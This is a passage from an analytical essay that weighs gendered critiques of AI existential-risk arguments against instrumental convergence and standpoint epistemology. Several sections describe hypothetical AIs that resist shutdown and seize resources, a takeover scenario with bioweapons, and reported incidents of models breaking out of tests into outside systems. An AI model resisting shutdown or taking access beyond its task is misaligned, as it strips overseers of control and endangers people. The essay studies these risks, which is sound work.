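The result changes if any of this changes. If the machine's goal were only 5,000 theorems, it could finish on the fifth day and would have no reason to resist being switched off on the tenth. If obeying its owners took priority over any number of theorems, it would also let them switch it off. If people ran the power stations, harming them would reduce the number of theorems it could prove. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a similar argument by Blake Richards and others, who expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity because it would depend on people as people depend on plants for oxygen. This dependence would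 protect people as long as the machine had no substitute for them.

The argument from instrumental convergence is conditional. It describes what a system would have reason to do if it had an open-ended goal and planned far ahead. People who accept this logic still disagree about whether developers will build such systems.

Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, think that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to have the wrong goals. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the other, and Bensinger and colleagues don't mention dominance in either.

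The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written partly as a criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that AIs with motives quite alien to ours could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Unlike Pinker, he is prepared to suppose that training produces strange minds, and he asks how much of that strangeness people could tolerate.

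Another question is whether people could intervene in time. Pinker advised against building a malevolent, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer." Swoboda and colleagues agree with him that people will have choices to make before a superintelligence exists, and point out that those who warn of extinction think so too, since they have asked for a pause in development. But Swoboda and colleagues doubt that choices made after that would help much, because a machine better than people at planning and persuasion could probably get what it needed anyway.

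A critic could still try to defend the content claim by arguing that it is masculine to imagine an agent that ranks everything by one number and treats people as obstacles or supplies. If real AI systems don't work like that, the case for AI risk is weaker, and the critic can show this by pointing to the systems. Calling the idea masculine adds only a guess about why theorists went wrong. Needing resources also isn't peculiar to domineering men. A woman who runs a vaccination campaign will vaccinate more children if she has more money, and fewer if someone fires her.

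The content claim is therefore true of only some versions of the case for AI risk. It is true of a story about a machine that wants to depose its masters, because that motive is modeled on a certain kind of man. The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't rely on such a motive, though it may be wrong about machines.

### The letters of autumn 2026

The gendered point came up again on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander, who had parodied Ted Chiang's diagnosis of Silicon Valley eight years earlier, accused Pinker of saying, or boosting other people who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", along with remarks about paranoia and unconventional lifestyles.

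In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (*Quillette*, 26 September), Pinker (2026) declined the debate, writing that such events reward zingers and engage "the psychology of dominance". In the only one he had done, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker apologized for any offence, denied ever having called Alexander names, and was puzzled by the accusation about men. He still thought most doom scenarios preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paper clips, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

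Judged by the 2015 essay, the accusation is about half right. Pinker argues there that the doom scenarios contain a mistake about intelligence, which a woman could make as easily as a man, not that people are scared only because they are male. His remark about female lines comes closer to that claim, since the word "telling" invites readers to draw a conclusion about the prophets. The accusation also covers things that other people said and Pinker passed on, and we can't judge that part from the essay.

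Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". He said he would answer the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. The two men disagreed about what AI will do and about whether Pinker had been arguing or insulting people. Alexander took these up separately, so readers can judge his replies about AI without deciding whether Pinker behaved well.

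The first argument Alexander answered is about how capable machines will become, unlike the alpha-male argument, which was about what goals they would have. Pinker had written that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient AI. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point such models will pass humans. He added that different abilities tend to rise together, in rats and primates as well as in successive AI models.

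Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record of predictions. In 2022, for example, the two had discussed whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failure to add one trophy to two others. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. This is the kind of reference check Ian Duncan recommended, and a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of AI progress. His record has no bearing on whether intelligence supplies goals, because he gave an argument on that question.

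Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with his own check of the record. He quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write, and observes that 2027, which its authors had considered the single most likely year, was about six weeks away. He acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. He also reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

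The passage Pinker quotes from *AI 2027* is a useful test of the content claim. In it, an AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, working around the people who live there. It eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because it finds them "too much of an impediment". Readers may find this preposterous, but the AI isn't trying to depose anyone or prove that it is on top. It regards people much as a builder regards trees on the site. A critic of the scenario would do better to ask why the AI wants so many factories and how it came to control them.

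The debate about AI risk has mostly continued without the gendered point. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, awards points on the meaning of "smarter", the value of probability estimates, the machine's dependence on human-made chips and electricity, and whether machines can suffer. None of the points concerns masculinity. Four days after the long reply, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) introduced a podcast interview with Pinker, and one of the advertised questions was "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Pinker asked the same question in 2015, but framed it in terms of alpha males.

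### What AI systems do

According to Robbins, Alexander believes a machine can have goals its builders never intended. The scorecard's Ayn Rand replies that a machine wants nothing and was built to please. Thinking about men can't settle this disagreement, but people can observe how AI systems behave.

Pinker appealed to this kind of evidence in 2019, when he wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". That was a fair point then. By September 2026, models from several developers had broken out of secure tests and into real companies. Those incidents fall far short of enslaving programmers, but they are a step in that direction.

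To learn whether a system wants control for its own sake, testers could give it a task along with a chance to gain access that the task doesn't require. A system that takes the access even when it doesn't help with the task looks more like Pinker's alpha male. One that takes it only when it helps looks more like the theorem-prover. If the system leaves the access alone even when it would help, its training has worked, at least in that test. Testers could also vary whether switching the system off would interfere with its work. The theorem-prover should resist shutdown only when it has work left to do.

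In its September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly when they broke into outside systems, and it found no attempt at concealment. These findings don't support the idea that the models wanted to dominate anyone, and if anything they fit Pinker's view that capable systems needn't have such a wish. But the models broke in because that seemed to help with their tasks, which shows that the wish isn't necessary for harm, as Pinker's opponents had been saying.

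The incidents don't show that the theorem-prover is a good model of real AI either. Being reckless on one task is far from having a long-term plan to gather resources and prevent shutdown. A system can overstep its limits through carelessness and still stop when someone tells it to.

Modern systems also complicate Pinker's fourth step. They have no testosterone and no evolutionary history, but developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, some of it by or about domineering men. The DAME essay raised a concern about robots that had learned from such people. A model might pick up their manner, or even something like their aims, by imitation. An alpha-male AI would then be a real product of its training rather than a projection. Researchers could investigate this by training otherwise similar models on different selections of text and giving them the same tests.

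## What does standpoint epistemology reply?

Defenders of AI risk arguments usually say that an arguer's sex has nothing to do with whether the argument is good. Standpoint epistemology challenges that answer. It is a family of views on which social position affects what people can know, and some marginalized groups can gain an advantage in knowing certain things. If these views are right, it is sometimes reasonable to ask who is warning about AI. How far they support a critic depends on what marginalized people know better than others, and why.

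### Three theses

Hegel argued that the relationship between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's activities than from the master's. Marx and Engels applied the idea to workers and employers, and in the 1970s several feminists applied it to women and men. Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, started from the sexual division of labour. Women's work as mothers and providers made their lives systematically different from men's, and Hartsock thought feminists could begin, though not complete, an account of society from that difference.

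Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after people's bodies and the places where they live, which leaves men in the ruling groups free to think about abstractions. The better women do this work, such as washing shirts, the less men notice that it is work.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides the theory into three theses:

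1. **Situated knowledge.** People's social identity and material conditions affect what they experience, and so what they are in a position to know.
2. **Achievement.** Nobody is born with a standpoint. People achieve one by thinking critically, usually together, about how power affects what they and others believe.
3. **Epistemic privilege.** Social disadvantage can bring advantages in knowledge.

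The achievement thesis, which is easy to overlook, holds that people have to work to gain a standpoint. For example, a woman whose boss ignores her suggestions may blame her own shyness until she talks to her colleagues and finds that he ignores all the women. Feminists call this consciousness-raising, and Toole compares it to the training that makes someone a mechanic or a doctor. Men can go through it too. Toole thinks marginalization makes some things easier to notice, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint.

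Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, writes that everyone in the debate rejects the idea that marginalized people automatically know better, and she doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held it. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, rejects it just as firmly. She criticizes the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular, and prefers the standpoints of marginalized people because she thinks they are less likely to fall for it. But she warns against romanticizing them, and says that their standpoints are not "innocent" and that belonging to a group doesn't produce science.

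### What a housekeeper knows

Wylie's main example comes from Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche, a Black domestic worker, takes a temporary job with a rich white family in North Carolina and gradually works out that they are covering up a murder.

The family assume that Blanche is stupid, so they talk in front of her as if she weren't there. She also cleans up their messes and takes out their rubbish. When something puzzles her, she asks Miz Minnie, who knows the local Black community and therefore a great deal about the white one. Miz Minnie tells her about the family's debts and feuds. Blanche has to read her employers correctly to make a living, but they don't need to read her to make theirs. And because she knows how two communities see the world, she doesn't need to believe the family's picture of itself.

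Blanche is fictional, and Neely could make her right, so the novel illustrates the thesis but isn't evidence for it. Wylie also gives a real case, from archaeology. Research on gender in past societies began to grow quickly when women first made up more than 20% of those entering the field. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, said they had no affiliation with feminism. Wylie concludes that being a woman in a very masculine discipline could lead someone to ask new questions even if she had never developed a feminist standpoint.

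She also says this advantage is limited, because oppressed people often lack schooling, information and theoretical tools. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border know in detail how managers get more work out of them, but they may not know why investors moved the factory there from West Virginia, or whether it will move to Indonesia next.

### "A mad form of the genetic fallacy"

When Harding called for a theory of science that pays systematic attention to the gender of scientists, some commentators accused her of "a mad form of the genetic fallacy". Rebecca Kukla and Laura Ruetsche, in *Contingent Natures and Virtuous Knowers* (2002), thought this melodramatic. On their reading, Harding wants a broader idea of rationality and isn't defending irrationality.

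Ruetsche, in *Virtue and Contingent History*, explains the broader idea by contrast with Bayesianism. A Bayesian starts with some degree of confidence in each hypothesis and adjusts it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The rule is the same for everybody, so it seems not to matter who the scientist is. Ruetsche is willing to accept the rule, but argues that people can apply it only to evidence that someone has collected and hypotheses that someone has thought of.

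Collecting evidence takes skill, and people's skills come from their histories. The astronomer Caroline Herschel found eight comets between 1786 and 1797, partly because she could recognize a comet on sight, while nearly everyone else had to follow the object's path first. Ruetsche compares Herschel's ability to Aristotelian virtue, which some readers understand as a trained capacity, not reducible to rules, to see what matters.

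Some of the relevant histories involve gender. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn sent students to observe primates in the wild. One of the men saw baboon troops organized around males, while one of the women, watching langurs, saw that much of the troop's attention centred on the infants. A later generation of primatologists, many of them women and many influenced by the women's movement, watched a wider range of animals and proposed different accounts of how the troops worked.

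Ruetsche's other case, which she calls "quasi-historical", is from archaeology. In the 1970s the leading archaeologists thought that early people lived by hunting big game, and wondered how they survived when the mammoths died out. Specialists who examined the worn edges of stone tools had evidence that people used many of them for foraging. Examining the tools was low-status work, done largely by women, and the leading archaeologists were slow to take notice of the evidence.

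Some invented numbers show why following the rule didn't help. Suppose an archaeologist is 80% confident that people lived on big game alone, and the wear on their tools is five times as likely if they also foraged than if they didn't. After reading about the wear, she should be only about 44% confident. A colleague who never reads about it stays at 80% without making any mistake in reasoning; the problem is that status determined whose evidence he saw.

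Neither case involves the genetic fallacy. Ruetsche says the later accounts of primates were better because the observations supported them better, not because their authors were less biased. The earlier researchers' sex and status help explain why evidence was missing, but later researchers still had to find it. A decade earlier, Margaret Crouch's limited defence of genetic arguments had also allowed this kind of explanation.

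A weakness of this defence is that it is much easier to tell whose personal history mattered after a discovery than before it. It makes sense that women would notice different things about male and female baboons than men would, but there is no similar reason to expect this with comets, even though Herschel was a woman. A critic who thinks that gender has distorted the study of AI therefore has to say which evidence is missing.

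### Where true beliefs come from

Harding asks for more than Ruetsche does. She points out that scientists are fairly good at removing values they don't share. If two teams with different politics repeat an experiment and get different results, someone will want to know why. But if every team shares an assumption, repeating the experiment won't expose it. Harding therefore wants researchers to study themselves and their communities as critically as they study their subject, which she calls "strong objectivity".

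People tend to explain errors by bias or upbringing, and true beliefs by the evidence alone. Harding thinks both have social causes, so she examines the causes of accepted beliefs as well as rejected ones. In her view, scientists have used the distinction between discovery and justification as an excuse not to examine discovery.

Harding's rule protects well against Bulverism. If true beliefs have social causes too, finding the cause of a belief can't show that it is false. Harding also rejects the relativist conclusion that every group's beliefs are true for that group. She says that sexist and feminist claims usually contradict each other, so they can't both be true, any more than the Earth can be both flat and round.

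A critic who traces the fear of AI to wounded status isn't practising Sandra Harding's strong objectivity unless they also ask where confidence about AI comes from. Companies make money from that confidence. Some professors built their reputations on saying that machines would never do what they now do, and critics who have worked for years on present harms have reasons to want attention to stay there. None of this shows who is right about extinction.

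Harding overstates her case when she writes that only people starting from marginalized lives can carry out a maximally critical study of scientists. In the 2010s it was mostly professional psychologists who showed that many famous results in psychology didn't hold up. She could answer that they were correcting bad methods, not assumptions their whole culture shared. That is fair, but she would need evidence that insiders rarely notice shared assumptions.

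### If everyone is biased

In 1993 the philosopher Louise Antony described what she called the bias paradox. Feminists criticize science for being male-biased, and many also say that nobody can be unbiased. If everyone is biased, it is hard to see why bias counts against anybody. If someone can be unbiased, scientists should try to be, and they seem to have no special need for marginalized standpoints. Lewis had given Freudians a similar choice when he asked whether all thoughts are tainted or only some.

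Antony's solution is to stop assuming bias is always bad. A doctor who expects common illnesses will diagnose most patients faster than one who takes every possibility equally seriously, but a doctor who expects a woman's chest pain to be anxiety will miss heart attacks. Both are biased, and we can check which bias leads to the truth by looking at what happened to the patients. This solution keeps the notion of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analytic feminists think their politics needs that notion because they want claims about oppression to be true or false.

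Checking may produce unwelcome results. Ruetsche reports a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that science might benefit from fierce competition between overconfident groups with domineering leaders, usually men, because rivals have a strong incentive to expose one another's wishful thinking. She hopes that justice and good science go together but doesn't claim to know that they do.

Antony's solution works less well for AI existential risk, because nobody can check forecasts of extinction against past cases. We can find out whether worried men or relaxed men have better predicted AI's capabilities a year ahead. A good record on those predictions is some evidence about their judgment, but it isn't direct evidence of which bias helps in assessing existential risk.

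### Is it the oppression that helps?

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but argues that this is because they usually have more relevant experience and more reason to pay attention. Except in some cases that depend on knowing what the experience itself is like, other people could in principle learn the same things. A male lawyer who has handled harassment cases for 20 years may know more about harassment at work than a woman whose bosses have treated her well.

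Marginalized people can also lack this advantage. Toole cites Dror's warnings that they may absorb the ideology that justifies their position, or have motives for not seeing their situation clearly. Someone who can't afford to leave a job may prefer to think the job is fair.

Toole replies that a tendency is enough. She borrows the idea of an epistemic peer, someone as likely as you are to be right about a question. Two friends who split restaurant bills in their heads and have been right equally often are peers. Someone with more evidence or better-trained judgment is in a better position than a peer. If you are redesigning a city block so that disabled people can use it, someone who uses a wheelchair there every day probably has evidence you lack.

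The reply keeps the thesis but makes it more modest. According to Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, social position can still stand in for advantages we can't observe. If you know nothing about two advisers except that one uses a wheelchair, it makes sense to ask that one about ramps. If you then learn that the other has spent ten years testing buildings with wheelchair users, the choice is no longer obvious. Similarly, someone's sex can be a clue to what they have experienced when you know little else about them, but you need that clue less once you have heard their evidence.

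Defenders have also had to answer the charge that the theory assumes an experience all women share. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology* explains that claims of epistemic privilege seem to require that the people who have it share something. Harding answers that there is no typical woman's life, and that researchers should start from many lives, including ones that conflict. This avoids the charge, but it means that nobody can speak for "women's" view of AI, and that survey averages can't supply one.

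### Who gets into the room

Activists and academics often put the theory into practice by telling privileged people to "pass the mic" to anyone in the meeting from a marginalized group. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls this "deference epistemology" and thinks it betrays the theory. As Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) summarizes his case, the practice turns marginalized people into caricatures, gives too much power to the elite among them, and weakens relationships between people working together.

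His point about elites is partly about sampling. A government panel on AI might include one professor from a poor country. She has probably had an unusual life to have reached the panel, and she may know little about the people back home who label training data for a few dollars a day. If the other members treat her opinion as those workers' opinion, the panel still hasn't heard from the workers and may stop trying to.

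The alternative is to seek evidence from people who are likely to have it and use it with other evidence. The essay from Cardiff defends something like this, but leaves open whether there are moral reasons to defer further. In Flint, Michigan, residents complained about brown, foul-smelling water after the city changed its supply in 2014. Officials should have listened, because the residents were the people drinking it. But finding out how much lead was in the water took laboratory tests, which neither deferring to the residents nor dismissing them could have replaced.

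### Standpoints in AI research

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply these ideas to the people who label examples for AI systems. Developers may ask several annotators whether a post is toxic and keep the majority's answer. Some disagreement is noise, but some arises because one annotator understands the post and the others don't. They mention models that wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic, and others that missed homophobic abuse.

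A majority vote can lose what a minority knows. Suppose one annotator in five understands a certain dialect, and three annotators picked at random vote on each post. At least two of them will understand the dialect for only about 10% of posts. For about 38%, exactly one will, and the other two can outvote that person. For the remaining 51% or so, none will. Having more annotators from the same pool vote on each post makes this worse, because those who know the dialect are then even less likely to form a majority.

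Fazelpour and Fleisher say that belonging to a marginalized group isn't the same as having a valuable standpoint associated with it. A developer who wants to fix the dialect problem needs people who know the dialect, and recruiting by race alone would include some who don't and exclude others who do. They also argue that disagreement is useful on complicated factual questions as well as on matters of taste or politics.

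In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) apply standpoint theory to their own education. Over six months, the three researchers recorded 16 hours of conversation about feeling out of place in AI research. In one story, students in an introductory data science course used medical records to predict insurance risk and were told to delete patients whose data were too far from the norm. The three realized they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about the people removed, then continued without their data.

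Their unease pointed to a real technical problem, as an invented example shows. Take 1,000 patients, 50 of them unusual:

| | Trained on everyone | Trained without the unusual patients |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 950 ordinary patients | 90 | 76 |
| Errors among the 50 unusual patients | 10 | 30 |
| Errors in total | 100 | 106 |

The second model makes more mistakes than the first overall, and three times as many about the unusual patients. But if the developers also delete those patients from the test, the second model seems better, with an error rate of 8% instead of 9.5%. A student who expects to be among the 50 has more reason than her classmates to ask about the missing column.

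Raman and colleagues recommend paying attention to such feelings as signals of harm. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) consider the related question of whether oppression can bring an "affective advantage". An uneasy student may have noticed something real, but someone who didn't share that unease would need the table to be convinced.

*Abstracted Away* is good evidence that position can affect what people notice, but weak evidence about how common the problem is, because it draws on three people who largely agree with one another and doesn't measure any model's errors. Táíwò's warning also applies, since the three are graduate students at private American universities who can report what it was like to delete the patients but can't speak for all of them.

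### Which questions about AI?

A marginalized standpoint plausibly helps most in understanding how existing systems harm people. Someone whose benefits stop because of an automated decision knows that it happened, how it affected her and whether anyone answered when she called. She is less well placed to say how often the system makes such mistakes, because that requires counting cases beyond her own and her neighbours'.

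Standpoint epistemology also helps identify whom a remedy would harm. Suppose a government slows AI development, or makes people prove their identity before they can use a powerful model. A migrant who relies on an AI translator at the doctor's, or who has no papers, will notice harms that the officials drafting the rule may miss. Her knowledge can show that the rule is unfair or badly designed. But whether the rule's benefits outweigh its harms also depends on how likely the danger is, which she can't learn from her position.

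**Forecasting how future systems will behave** is different because nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so nobody has the kind of experience that made Blanche a good detective. A closer comparison is Wylie's factory workers, whose knowledge of the factory floor didn't extend to the movement of capital. Experiments and the record of past progress are the main evidence on how far AI capabilities will go and whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it is much more capable.

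Parts of the forecast do concern people, though. The second step of the four-step argument for AI existential risk is that training may give systems goals that nobody wanted. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters paid by the answer may know that they have no time to check facts and tend to reward whatever sounds confident, which a professor who has never done the job could easily miss. That would be evidence about what training reinforces, and it might make the second step more plausible.

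The third step, that people will lose the ability to switch the systems off, depends partly on how institutions behave. Junior employees and people who have dealt with large bureaucracies may know that a system is hard to stop once an organization depends on it, or that ordinary staff often find ways to shut things down. Either way, their evidence would be about how people in institutions behave, and researchers would still have to find out what the machine does.

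Jacob Coxon learned about OpenAI and Anthropic through an insider's access, and a person can work inside an AI company without being marginalized in it. Standpoint theory therefore adds nothing to his knowledge unless his position also let him see something that other insiders had reason not to see.

### "Because you are a man"

Mrs Bulver may well have a standpoint on Mr Bulver, but it gives her no knowledge about the sides of a triangle. After years of marriage, she could know better than he does how often he corrects people and how he reacts to being corrected. If she has compared experiences with other wives, she may even have a good theory of why husbands behave this way.

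Pamela McCorduck was in a stronger position than most people who attribute the fear of AI to men's anxieties. As a woman who knew the field's founders and wrote its history, she closely resembles Wylie's insider-outsider. Standpoint theory therefore gives some reason to take her seriously when she says that brilliant men hate the thought of being outshone, perhaps more seriously than the men's own denials. It gives less reason to trust her about Musk or Hawking in particular, unless she had watched them as closely as she watched the founders. It gives no reason to think that understanding men well makes someone a better judge of whether a machine will resist being switched off.

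"He says so because he is a man" also implies that a man can't think beyond his social position. Harding disagrees, pointing out that Hegel was not a slave, that Marx was not a factory worker, and that men such as John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass produced feminist knowledge. She says men have a duty to produce it. In her view, marginalized lives supply research problems, but the answers may lie elsewhere. Kukla (2008) describes objectivity as being accountable to what is real, with different standpoints giving different access to the same objective truths. If the truths are the same for everyone, a man can be right about one, and a woman with better access can show him what he missed.

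A critic who uses standpoint epistemology against an argument for AI risk, or against a reassuring one, has to say what its author missed. A former rater could tell a safety researcher, "You assume that we checked the answers, but we had 30 seconds for each one." Her job explains how she knows this, and the researcher can check her claim against the time logs.

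## Can social position decide which risks get proposed?

A rater who tells a safety researcher about the 30-second limit is correcting an assumption the researcher has already made. A hypothesis that nobody in the field has thought of is harder to notice. According to the agenda claim, missing hypotheses are likely when a narrow group defines a field. The best philosophical support for this claim comes from work on biology.

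### The best of a biased set

The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, starts by granting her opponents nearly everything. They hold that testing filters out the prejudices of whoever thought of a hypothesis. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that scientists test hypotheses with perfect fairness. She then argues as follows:

1. Scientists can't compare a hypothesis with every possible rival. They compare it with the rivals that somebody has thought of and developed far enough to test.
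2. Social influences affect which rivals people think of.
3. Fair testing picks the best hypothesis on the list, but it can't add one that is missing.
4. So if every hypothesis on the list has the same bias, the winner will have it too.

For example, if men in a deeply sexist society came up with all the theories of women's behaviour, fair testing would select "the best of the sexist rivals". That theory would also seem better confirmed each time it beat a rival.

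An invented example shows how much it can matter when a possible explanation is left out. A patient comes home from a trip with a fever. Her doctor considers only flu and typhoid, thinks they are equally likely, and then finds that the patient has a low platelet count. If 20% of flu patients and 10% of typhoid patients have a count that low, the probability of flu is now 67%. A colleague who grew up where malaria is common asks about malaria. The doctor agrees that, before the platelet count, malaria was as likely as each of the other two, and 60% of malaria patients have a count that low.

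| Disease | Chance of a low count | Probability with two diseases considered | Probability with three considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 20% | 67% | 22% |
| Typhoid | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| Malaria | 60% | not considered | 67% |

The doctor's arithmetic was correct, and the blood test hasn't changed. The colleague thought of malaria because of her childhood, but the evidence for it is the platelet count. Nobody had to argue that the flu diagnosis was wrong because of where the doctor grew up. Okruhlik can therefore hold that the discovery of hypotheses matters to their justification without committing the genetic fallacy.

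In *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, Finnur Dellsén identifies and repairs a weak point in Okruhlik's version of the argument. Okruhlik holds that testing can only show that one theory is better than its available rivals. But scientists also say that some theories are probably true, and a defender of the traditional view can reply that they judge each theory on its own evidence, regardless of which others have been proposed. Dellsén answers that a new theory is itself a kind of evidence, because it shows that the old one had more competition than anybody realized. In the decade after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists gathered little new relevant data, yet they reasonably lost confidence in Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory of the ether. In the table, flu remains twice as likely as typhoid throughout, but the doctor was wrong to put the probability of flu at 67%.

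She could have protected herself a little by leaving room for diseases she hadn't thought of. If she had treated "something else" as a third possibility, as likely as the other two, and guessed that it would produce a low count 15% of the time, she would have put flu at 44%. Philosophers call this third possibility a catch-all hypothesis. But the 15% is a guess, since nobody can work out what an unknown disease would do to a platelet count.

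### Hunters and gatherers

Okruhlik's examples include an old account of human evolution. Darwin wrote that men needed reason and invention to defend their families and hunt, and that selection therefore sharpened their minds. He thought it fortunate for women that fathers pass on their qualities to daughters too. Anthropologists who accepted this "man the hunter" account interpreted early stone tools as hunting equipment.

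Dellsén writes that nobody seriously challenged the picture until women entered evolutionary anthropology in significant numbers in the 1970s. According to the new account, "woman the gatherer", pregnant and nursing women needed more food and invented tools to get it. They would have used sticks and reeds to dig, carry and prepare plants, long before anyone made stone tools for hunting. The account drew on research suggesting that women's gathering supplied up to 80% of the diet in societies that anthropologists had called hunter-gatherers.

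That figure was a good reason to stop assuming that hunting fed everybody. It is weaker evidence about who invented tools, because it is an upper figure and because recent foragers may not live as early humans did. Sticks and reeds also rot, so archaeologists would find few of them whether or not women had used them first. The evidence therefore gave researchers reason to stop treating the old account as the only plausible one, but it didn't establish the new one. Okruhlik doesn't claim more than this. She says the new account matters because it exposed an assumption that researchers had treated as part of the evidence.

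*Biology and Society* (1998), a book review in the journal *Dialogue*, raises two doubts about her cases. Many come from fields where the evidence was so thin that people regarded the theories as speculative even at the time, so they may not be typical of science. We also know about these cases only because somebody corrected the mistakes, which suggests that science can correct itself. The second doubt seems to me only half right. If Dellsén's history is accurate, the correction came after the field's membership changed, and it might have taken much longer if the membership had stayed the same.

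### Thirteen explanations of the female orgasm

In *Pre-Theoretical Evolutionary Assumptions in Explanations of Female Sexuality*, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (1993) examined thirteen explanations of why women have orgasms. Twelve assumed that orgasm was an adaptation, meaning it evolved because it helped women reproduce. According to the most popular one, orgasm rewarded women for frequent intercourse, which kept couples together to raise their children.

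Lloyd checked these explanations against studies of women. Only about 20% to 35% of women always or almost always have an orgasm from intercourse alone, so the reward is unreliable. The theorists had cited some of the studies that report this but didn't mention the problem. Another explanation was that orgasm makes a woman lie still afterwards, so she retains more sperm. Two of its supporters wrote that the "average individual" needs about five minutes of rest after orgasm, but their source, Alfred Kinsey's 1948 report, covered only men.

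Lloyd also describes a researcher who recorded orgasms in female macaques and used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. When she pointed out that most of the females' orgasms happened during sex with other females, he said he knew that but was only interested in "the important orgasms". This is one anecdote about an unnamed man, but it shows how generous Okruhlik was to assume that testing is fair.

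The thirteenth explanation was that female orgasm is a by-product. Males need orgasms to reproduce, both sexes develop from the same embryonic structures, and so women have orgasms for much the same reason that men have nipples. A man, Donald Symons, published this account in 1979. Lloyd found it plausible and added a careful comparison of the theories with data about women. Some feminists attacked the account for belittling women's sexuality, and *Objectivity and orgasm* (2020) argues that it is itself male-centred. So the sex of researchers is a poor guide to which of them will propose the missing rival explanation.

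Later evidence has weakened some of these explanations more than others. *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* (Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa, 2022) reports that current evidence shows no role for orgasm in transporting sperm and no link between women's orgasms and how many children they have. The by-product account is still disputed. One objection is that it doesn't explain why female orgasm has remained so complex and intense if it has no function.

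Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner have since proposed that orgasm descends from a reflex that triggered ovulation in early mammals. Rabbits still ovulate in response to mating, and Pavličev and colleagues found that fluoxetine, a drug that inhibits orgasm in people, affected this response. The two reflexes could have evolved separately, so the result doesn't prove the explanation. But the proposal does show that Lloyd's list of thirteen explanations was incomplete too, even after she had checked it for bias.

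### Blind spots without bias

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued more generally in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that would have explained their evidence about as well as the ones they accepted. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Today's scientists are probably missing such theories too, so he recommends withholding belief from even the best theories about fundamental matters.

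Stanford's argument doesn't depend on gender, since even a perfectly fair community could miss a theory because it is hard to think of. The argument is also disputed. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, for example, denies that history gives evidence of plausible missing theories in any particular field.

A critic of AI risk arguments could use Stanford's argument without mentioning men, but it would count equally against the critic's own forecasts, since people who expect AI to remain harmless may also have failed to think of something. Okruhlik's argument is more useful to the critic because it suggests where to look. If the people in a field have similar lives, it makes sense to ask what someone with a different life would have noticed. Until someone identifies a specific omission, their similarity justifies at most giving more probability to possibilities nobody has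 proposed, which doesn't tell us whether the danger is greater or smaller than they think.

### A slower catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) hypothesizes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions, a possibility she thinks the debate about AI has neglected. Each disruption would be survivable, but together they would weaken societies until some further shock caused a collapse from which humanity couldn't recover. She calls this accumulative risk. Most discussion concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligence or similarly powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe.

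Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars, all without any single machine having planned it.

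The weakest part of the hypothesis is the claim that humanity couldn't recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. Disruption did spread fast, but that same connected world developed vaccines within a year and recovered. She acknowledges that the hypothesis needs more work, including simulations of how such disruptions combine.

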